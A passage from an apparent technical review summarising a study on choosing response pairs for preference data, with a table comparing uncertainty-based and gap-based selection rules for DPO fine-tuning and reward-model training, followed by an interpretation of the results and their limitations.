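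Using uncertainty to choose comparisons has a weaker record. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open language models answer about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble estimated the score and uncertainty of each response, a selection rule picked two responses per prompt, and a large language model judged them. Melikidze and colleagues then used each resulting data set to train a standard reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

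| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain result | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely best responses | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One likely best, one likely worst | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
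| Always the same small and large model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. Choosing the comparisons with the most uncertain results produced a significantly worse fine-tuned model than random selection did, and a slightly but not significantly better reward model. Choosing comparisons with large gaps improved both models, and 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones.

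The rule that close pairs are the most informative applies to measuring the gap between two scores precisely. DPO instead trains the model to favour one response over another, and a clear difference in quality provides a more reliable training signal. Melikidze and colleagues found that rules designed to find the best response often paired two strong answers, which differed little in quality.

The large-gap rules use uncertainty mainly to find pairs that might differ a lot. None of the nine rules in the study picked pairs by the largest predicted gap alone, so it isn't clear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed. The results also depend on the training method, since random pairs did very well with two alternatives to DPO once the data set was large. The rules reduce only the number of judgments needed, because the system still had to generate all 30 responses to every prompt.
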